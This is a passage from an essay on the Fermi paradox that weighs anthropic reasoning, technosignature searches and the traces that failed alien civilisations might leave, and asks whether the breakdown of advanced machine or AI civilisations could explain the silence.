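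Self-sampling has equally strange results. In *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines that humanity knows it is alone and will survive until the universe ends. Of two theories about the universe, one predicts a trillion times as many observers because the universe lasts longer. A philosopher who uses self-sampling says that the shorter future is a trillion times more likely. Häggström concludes that we are still confused about this kind of reasoning. That seems right, so the strange results of self-indication are no reason to prefer self-sampling.

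### Timing, lost observers and simulations

Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, then objected in *SIA won't doom you* that it ignores time. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is. If a million civilisations reached our stage at about the same moment, none would have had time to reach the others, and the Galaxy would be crowded without any late filter. The ages of planets make this a remarkable coincidence, but self-indication would also multiply its probability by a million.

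As in the grabby model, expanding civilisations prevent later ones from arising in the space they take, so an unsettled Galaxy is weaker evidence for rare expansion than it first appears. Under self-indication, this effect doesn't weaken the evidence, because worlds with more expansion have fewer observers like us. Xu quotes an example by Olson and Ord, in which you think it equally likely that expanders travel at 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Slow expanders could have reached us from only 1/729 as much space, which leaves room for hundreds of times as many civilisations at our stage. Self-indication would therefore make you 99.9% sure that expansion is slow. It is hard to believe that we could learn so much about the speed of spacecraft from our existence alone.

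Xu's own objection, which comes from interviews with Carl Shulman, accepts self-indication and applies it to simulated people too. A civilisation that spread between galaxies could run computer simulations of people with experiences like ours. If simulated people outnumbered the people in unexpanded civilisations by a trillion to one, self-indication would favour a universe with successful expansion by the same factor. We would probably be in a simulation, and self-indication would tell us little about where the filter lies for civilisations outside it. Even a small chance that simulated people would have experiences is enough to outweigh Grace's factor of a million. Anyone who uses self-indication to argue for a late filter therefore has to explain why it should not also apply to simulated people.

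### Finnveden's estimate

Lukas Finnveden calculated how common expanding civilisations should be if we take our existence into account. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, estimates that probes at 80% of the speed of light could have reached our Galaxy from about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ suitable planets. Call this number N, and let f be the fraction of such planets that produce an expander. Three factors determine how likely each value of f is:

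- Before any evidence, every power of ten is about equally likely, which gives a density proportional to 1/f.
- Self-indication multiplies this by f, because more civilisations mean more observers like us.
- The absence of visitors multiplies it by e^(−fN).

The first two cancel and leave e^(−fN), whose median is 0.69/N, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. His full simulation gives 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. Expanders are then about as common as they can be without making our empty Galaxy surprising. On average, travellers from Earth would find 95% of the universe within their reach already occupied. Without us, other civilisations would eventually take about two-thirds of the rest.

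Finnveden instead prefers Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. On this view, our existence is no evidence that civilisations are common. But every copy of us in the universe will make the same choice as we do, so our choices matter more if there are many copies. Someone who cares about the total outcome should therefore act like someone who accepts the self-indication assumption. For a late filter, this effect roughly cancels out, because if nobody can leave their solar system, there may be far more copies of us but each can influence far less.

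These results aren't evidence against machine failure, because Finnveden deliberately leaves out severe late filters. He assumes that at least one civilisation in 10,000 expands. If 100 million civilisations have arisen in our Galaxy, machine failure can explain the silence only if each one's chance of expanding is about 7 in a billion. With his lower limit, the silence is compatible with only about one civilisation at our stage per 1.7 trillion suitable planets, but if the limit is removed, every suitable planet could produce one. Self-indication would then favour the crowded universe by about 1.7 trillion to one, so even an initial probability of one in a billion would become odds of 1,700 to 1 in favour. Finnveden acknowledges that self-indication puts a lot of weight on severe late filters.

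### How much depends on the rule

Published models differ in how they reason from our existence. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Olson and Ord used self-indication, while Hanson and colleagues implicitly used self-sampling. Sandberg and colleagues, who draw no special conclusion from our existence, find that the silence is evidence that life is rare and the filter is early.

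The table shows how much this choice matters. The starting probabilities are invented, and a million times as many civilisations reach our stage in the "common" case as in the "rare" case.

| Explanation | Before looking at the sky | After finding it silent | With self-indication as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare | 75% | 88% | Less than 0.001% |
| They are common and some visibly expand | 15% | 0% | 0% |
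| They are common and something other than machine failure quietly stops them | 9% | 11% | 90% |
| They are common and machine failure stops them | 1% | 1% | 10% |

Self-indication raises the probability of a late filter from 12% to near certainty, so the case for one here rests almost entirely on that rule. But it doesn't change the relative odds of the late filters, because they all allow the same number of observers. Machine failure therefore remains one-ninth as likely as the other late filters combined. One of these is Ivliev's suggestion that few civilisations ever build self-extending industry in space, in which case the machines we are looking for never existed and could not have broken down.

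The odds between late filters would change if some were stricter than others. A filter that lets through one civilisation in a billion is compatible with a thousand times as many silent civilisations as one that lets through one in a million, so self-indication favours it by up to a thousand to one. Self-indication therefore gives most support to obstacles without exceptions. Machine failure would have to stop civilisations almost without exception to compete with a physical barrier, such as interstellar dust that destroyed every probe. Such a barrier could leave every civilisation and its machines unharmed at home.

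## Observations that could tell the explanations apart

Our existence gives us no reason to prefer machine failure to any other quiet late filter, so we have to choose between them based on what we can observe. Astronomers have searched for technosignatures since 1960 without a confirmed detection. How much we can infer from this depends on how thoroughly they have searched.

### What the searches have covered

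Radio signals have been searched for the longest. In 2020 Danny Price and colleagues at the search project Breakthrough Listen reported on 1,327 stars within about 160 light years. They found no transmitters as powerful as Arecibo's planetary radar, which they would have detected if it had been pointing at us in the right band at the time. But a signal could come from any direction, at any frequency, strength or time. In 2018 Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar estimated that the fraction of this range covered by radio searches was about the size of a large hot tub compared with the Earth's oceans.

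Heat is harder to hide, because any machine that uses a star's light has to release the energy afterwards, mostly as infrared radiation. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues used data from NASA's WISE satellite to look for this waste heat in about 100,000 galaxies. They found no galaxy that re-emitted more than 85% of its starlight as mid-infrared heat, and only 50 were bright enough for the share to exceed half. One of the 50 is Arp 220, where newly formed stars heat thick dust, and the others probably have natural explanations too.

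If none of the 100,000 galaxies passes the 85% mark, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every 100,000 galaxies do. Each galaxy would have produced about 100 million civilisations at the rate that Garrett's optimistic figures imply for ours, so fewer than one civilisation in three trillion can have enclosed its galaxy's stars. This severely limits conspicuous expansion, but a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light would have gone unnoticed.

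In our own galaxy, astronomers look for Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors around a single star. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* notes that searches with two earlier infrared satellites found none. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues at Project Hephaistos examined about five million stars and found seven, all red dwarfs, that gave off more infrared light than they could explain. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion then found radio sources close to three of the seven. They concluded that a dusty galaxy far behind each of these three stars was supplying the extra infrared, and that similar chance alignments could probably account for all seven. If so, fewer than about 60,000 stars in the Galaxy have swarms that this search could have recognised, but there could still be tens of thousands.

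The search for probes in the Solar System has hardly begun. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* proposes what to look for but does not report a search. A self-replicating probe might have used the Moon as its factory and built nuclear reactors there from local material. The reactors would have left unusual ratios of thorium to certain isotopes of neodymium and barium. Traces of asteroid mining would be much harder to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. The probe might also have buried a gift among asteroid remains on the Moon, where only a species with advanced instruments could find it.

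Crawford points out that a radio search can find only civilisations whose signals are passing us now, whereas the Solar System could hold evidence from any part of its 4.5-billion-year history. Even simple objects might be noticeable. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, calculates that the survey at the Rubin Observatory in Chile could detect a flat, unspinning mirror the size of a drinks coaster from as far away as the Sun. But the mirror would have to be reflecting sunlight straight at us, and the chance of that at any given moment is about one in 200,000.

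The weight Ivliev can put on the absence of alien probes depends on how likely we were to notice them. Suppose existing observations had a 1% chance of revealing a small dormant probe if one were here. We would then have a 99% chance of missing it, so not having seen one is almost no evidence that none is here. We can be far more confident that aliens have not settled the Earth.

### How long a civilisation could last unnoticed

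Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, try to turn the silence into a limit on how long civilisations last. They shorten the Drake equation to

N = (habitable planets) × f × L ÷ (time for which a planet supports life)

where f is the fraction of habitable planets that ever produce a technological civilisation and L is the civilisation's lifetime. They take a million Earth-like planets and 5 billion years, and optimistically set f to 1:

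N = 1,000,000 × L ÷ 5,000,000,000 = L ÷ 5,000

We know of only one civilisation, our own, so they require N to be at most 1, which means L is at most about 5,000 years.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Rahvar and Rouhani consider from 100,000 to 10 million planets plausible, which puts the limit between 50,000 and 500 years. If only one habitable planet in 1,000 produces a civilisation, it rises to 5 million years. N is also an average. With lifetimes of 10,000 years, we would expect two other civilisations at any time, but there would still be a 14% chance of none.

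A more basic problem is that we could easily have missed a second civilisation. Rahvar and Rouhani argue that signals from any civilisation that broadcast during the past 100,000 years should be reaching us now. But we see each place at only one moment of its past. If a civilisation 50,000 light years away began broadcasting 80,000 years ago and stopped 5,000 years later, its last signal passed the Earth 25,000 years ago. Rahvar and Rouhani accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years fit the lack of signals, because such civilisations might never find one another. They also stress that their figure is an upper limit, not a prediction.

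Even a firm limit of 5,000 years would not explain the absence of probes. On the same assumptions, a new civilisation appears every 5,000 years, so a million would appear in 5 billion years. The pass probability would have to be about 7 in 10 million for an even chance that none of them sent out anything that spread. The limit also applies equally to war, disease and machine failure, so it doesn't show what ends civilisations.

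A civilisation might also survive but stop being detectable. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, assumes that we can detect a technology from the time it becomes powerful enough until it has improved about a millionfold, when something we wouldn't recognise replaces it. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, so

detection window ≈ 20 × doubling time

If technology doubles in power every century, the window of detectability lasts about 2,000 years. It shrinks to 500 years if the doubling time is 25 years, and to 100 years if it is five. A superintelligence that doubled its technology every year would be detectable for only about 20 years. Human radio has already become harder to detect, because within 50 years billions of weak, directional devices replaced a few powerful transmitters that broadcast in all directions.

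The millionfold range is a guess, but the result depends weakly on it, since a trillionfold range would only double the window. The assumption that advanced technology becomes invisible matters more. It is plausible for radio but not for waste heat, which Garrett recommends searching for. He also acknowledges that a civilisation might leave an automatic beacon running for thousands of years after moving on to other technology.

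In 2024 Garrett had explained the same silence by supposing that AI soon destroys civilisations. Both papers arrive at one or two detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. Nearly all the others are dead under the 2024 explanation but alive and using better equipment under the other, so we cannot tell from radio silence which is right.

### Possible signs of life

Finding life elsewhere could weaken the rarity explanation, and Bostrom argues that it could be bad news for us. Two possible signs of such life have attracted particular attention.

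In 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled into a rock called Cheyava Falls in a dry river valley on Mars. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that the rocks there contain organic carbon and tiny spots rich in iron phosphate and iron sulphide. On Earth, microbes often produce such minerals as they feed on organic matter, but chemistry without life can produce them too. NASA calls the find a potential biosignature. The rover has stored a sample, and laboratories on Earth would probably have to examine it to determine whether life produced the minerals.

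The other candidate is K2-18b, a planet about 124 light years away with more than eight times the Earth's mass. In April 2025 Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues reported possible signs of dimethyl sulphide, or a closely related gas, in data from the James Webb Space Telescope. On Earth, these gases come mainly from marine microbes. Other groups that analysed the data found no statistically significant evidence for either gas, and further observations by Renyu Hu and colleagues did not clearly show either. Rahvar and Rouhani mention the claim when they count red dwarfs among the stars that could have planets with life, but the evidence for it is too weak to add much support.

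NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory is meant to examine about 25 potentially habitable planets. Finding life on several of them would almost rule out the idea that life rarely starts, unless it had spread from one to another. Finding none would be less conclusive, because even if one such planet in ten had detectable life, there would be about a 7% chance that all 25 appeared lifeless.

### What a failed machine civilisation would leave

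In *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015), Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley-James asked what astronomers elsewhere would see if we destroyed ourselves. They considered nuclear war, engineered disease, runaway self-copying machines and several kinds of pollution, but not the failure of an advanced AI. Such an AI would probably leave some of the same traces, depending on how it failed.

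If the machine simply halted and the factories stopped with it, the best clue might be chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases with no important natural source. Some break down within about ten years, while others last up to 100,000. If a planet's air contained only the long-lived ones, production had probably stopped. But as Stevens and colleagues note, the inhabitants might still be alive and have given up CFCs, as humans largely have.

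If rival parts of the AI fought a nuclear war, the radiation would make the planet's air glow green, and smoke and dust would darken its atmosphere for years. The flash would be far too faint for us to see. Stevens and colleagues calculate that a flash outside the Solar System would be noticeable only if the weapons released about a billion times as much energy as all the nuclear weapons on Earth.

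Runaway self-copying machines could turn much of a planet's living matter into fine artificial sand. The sand would brighten sharply when the star was directly behind the observer, because the grains would then hide their own shadows. The Moon brightens by about 40% for this reason. Rain and rivers would carry the sand into the sea within several thousand years. Stevens and colleagues think the sand is the only trace on their list that a living civilisation would not also produce.

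The table combines their estimates of how long the traces last with the rate of one new civilisation per century that Garrett's figures imply. The last column shows how many examples we should expect in the Galaxy at any time if every civilisation ended that way.

| Trace | How long it stays detectable | Expected number in the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Glow and dust from a nuclear war | Up to 5 years | Up to 0.05 |
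| Gases from mass death by disease | 1 to 30 years | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Sand made of dead self-copying machines | More than 1,000 years | More than 10 |
| Industrial gases | 10 to 100,000 years | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| A ring of debris around the planet | Up to 100,000 years | Up to 1,000 |
| Nuclear waste dumped into the star | More than 100,000 years | More than 1,000 |

Even if the galaxy held 1,000 dead civilisations, there would be only one for every hundred million stars. Stevens and colleagues expected the James Webb telescope to study the atmospheres of Earth-like planets only out to about 33 light years, a range that includes a few hundred stars. The chance that any of the 1,000 lies that close is roughly 1 in 250,000, so the fact that we haven't found one is no evidence that none exist.

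#### Abandoned swarms

Larger structures would be visible from much further away, and it is tempting to assume that they would also outlast their builders. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, shows that most would not. The collectors in a Dyson swarm travel on orbits at many different angles. If nobody steers them and their orbits become random, each can expect to hit another after about

orbital period ÷ (2π × fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks)

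A complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would last about two months (one year divided by 6.3), and a swarm that blocked 1% of the light would last about 16 years. Each crash also scatters fragments fast enough to destroy other collectors, so once collisions become common, they could destroy the complete swarm within days.

Builders could delay collisions by putting the collectors on nested orbits that never cross. But the pull of planets slowly distorts the orbits, and a planet like Jupiter would wreck such a swarm at the Earth's distance in a few hundred thousand years. Lacki expects most abandoned swarms to be gone within a few million years. Swarms are most likely to survive far from their star or around lone red dwarfs with no large planets. Searches for cooler swarms, which glow at longer wavelengths, might therefore have a better chance of finding abandoned ones.

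A working control system could keep a swarm intact for much longer. Lacki calculates that the pressure of the star's light could correct the orbits in a system like ours, so the collectors might need no fuel for steering. A glowing swarm is therefore fairly good evidence of working machines. If machines typically maintain their swarms for a billion years and an abandoned swarm lasts another million, about 999 out of every 1,000 swarms we could see would still be working.

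Because of the same decay, we can conclude less from the search of 100,000 galaxies. If settlers enclosed the stars of a galaxy one after another but each swarm failed within a few million years, only a thin band of stars would be enclosed at any time, and the galaxy would look almost normal. The search puts an upper limit on how many galaxies have well-maintained swarms now, but not on how many once had them.

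A ruined Dyson swarm would support the machine failure hypothesis by showing that a huge machine had stopped working. But it would also pose a problem for the hypothesis, because a civilisation able to build a swarm could also have launched probes, and we would have to explain why it never did.

Some of the wreckage might reach us. Once collisions have ground a swarm into grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across, the light of a Sun-like star blows them into interstellar space. Crawford and Lacki both suggest looking for such grains in lunar soil, where a few might have landed softly enough to remain recognisable. Ordinary space industry produces debris too, so a civilisation could leave such grains without building a swarm or travelling between stars. Finding grains from many different sources would show that civilisations had often reached space, which would count strongly against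 rarity, but it wouldn't show what had happened to those civilisations.

### How each finding would change the odds

The next table applies the rule that an observation favours whichever explanation makes that observation more probable. "Rare intelligence" covers every hard step after the first simple life. "Quiet machines" are working machines we have not noticed because they either stay at home or spread without using much energy. "Raises" means that the finding makes the explanation more probable.

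| Finding | Rare life | Rare intelligence | Other catastrophes | Machine failure | Quiet machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread simple life | Lowers greatly | Raises | Raises | Raises | Raises |
| Widespread complex life | Lowers greatly | Lowers if complex cells were the hard step; raises if it comes later | Raises | Raises | Raises |
| Industrial ruins | Lowers greatly | Lowers greatly | Raises | Raises | Raises a little |
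| Machines still running without makers | Lowers greatly | Lowers greatly | Raises | Lowers | Raises |
| A lasting machine civilisation in our Galaxy | Lowers greatly | Lowers greatly | Lowers | Lowers greatly | Raises |
| Continued silence in deeper searches | Raises a little | Raises a little | Lowers very slightly | Lowers very slightly | Lowers a little |

Finding simple or complex life beyond Earth would support every late filter equally, so it would make machine failure more probable but would not favor it over war.

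Finding ruins would be strong evidence against both kinds of rarity. Ruins are so hard to find that if even one turned up among the few planets we can examine, civilisations would have to be very common or their traces very durable. Ruins would support the quiet-machine explanation less than the catastrophe explanations, because civilisations that still have working machines would leave fewer ruins.

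Machines still running after their makers died out would show that technology can survive whatever killed its builders. That would fit an epidemic or a falling birth rate, but not a general rule that advanced machines break down. The kind of machine matters, though, because a solar-powered beacon might keep flashing long after the AI that ran everything else had halted.

The last row refers to searches for technology, not life. Suppose a better survey would have a 1% chance of finding a dead civilisation's traces if there were any in the Galaxy, and a 10% chance of finding quiet machines. The probability of finding nothing would then be 100% if civilisations are rare, 99% if they die and 90% if they become quiet machines. It would take many such surveys to change the relative odds of these explanations much.

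### Pairs that no planned telescope can separate

Machine failure and other catastrophes differ clearly in only one row, the one for machines that outlive their makers. Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of some other catastrophe, and ten dead industrial planets are then discovered. If a halted AI and a war would leave the same gases, each discovery has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1. The mixture of old gases might in principle show whether production stopped suddenly or declined over centuries, as it would in a shrinking population, but a war can stop production as suddenly as a halted AI can.

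Rare intelligence is almost as hard to separate from machine failure. A future telescope might find complex life on 25 planets and no technology on any of them, which is what we would expect if intelligence is rare. But we would almost certainly see the same thing if every such planet produced one civilisation in 5 billion years, that civilisation's AI soon failed and the ruins stayed visible for 100,000 years. Each planet would then have a 1 in 50,000 chance of showing ruins when we looked, so the chance of seeing any among the 25 would be about 1 in 2,000.

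Crawford notes that a galaxy with many planets rich in life but no visible technology might contain hidden civilisations, or might have a filter between complex life and technology.

A broken machine and a quiet one could in theory differ in their waste heat, but the difference may be far too small to measure. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth, warmed by the Sun, radiates about 6,000 times as much. An AI using that much power on an Earth-like planet around another star would add less than one part in 5,000 to the planet's heat, which no planned telescope could detect. Waste heat could rule out only machines that use enormous amounts of energy.

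Crawford suspects we may eventually have to send probes to other planetary systems to resolve such ambiguities. A probe that landed among ruins could look for records, check whether the machines had stopped before or after their makers died, and try to restart one of them. At 1% of the speed of light, a probe would take more than 400 years to reach even the nearest star.

### Humanity's own AI as a test

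We can study how advanced machines fail without finding the ruins of a distant civilization. The most informative test would be a machine, not yet built, that could run for decades without engineers while repairing its hardware, revising its own code, reversing its mistakes and continuing to do useful work.

A long record of stability in our own machines would count against some versions of the hypothesis. If a machine takes 100 years to launch a probe and runs a constant risk of breakdown, Garrett's 100 million civilisations stay silent only if their machines last less than about five and a half years on average. Under those conditions, a machine of ours would have only about a 0.4% chance of running unaided for 30 years. But such a record would be much weaker evidence against a fault that takes effect late, such as a dormant design error or a discovery in physics that makes the machine's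 goals meaningless.

We may also get a small-scale test of what happens to untended swarms. Ivliev describes SpaceX's plan, announced in June 2026, for up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres in orbit. He cautions that this is a commercial ambition that nobody has shown to be workable. So many satellites would need constant steering to avoid one another, and if their control system failed, we would see how quickly collisions multiplied. Lacki thinks collisions have probably already begun to multiply among the satellites and debris now in orbit.

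Our own AI will be only one case, so its failure would be weak evidence that advanced AI almost always fails. If we start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, there is a 0.1% chance that the rate is above 99.9%. A failure of our AI would raise that chance only to 0.2%, because it would also be quite likely to fail if half of all such machines worked.

Success would be much stronger evidence against near-universal failure, provided that it meant sending out something that lasted and spread, not just a century of reliable service. Our success would be about 70 million times more likely if half of civilisations get that far than if only 7 in a billion do.

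Even that would not settle the matter, because "nearly all" allows exceptions. If one civilisation in 100 million succeeded and went on to fill the Galaxy, almost everyone who ever lived might belong to it. They would find a success in their own past however many other civilisations had failed, since any that failed completely would have nobody left to record it.
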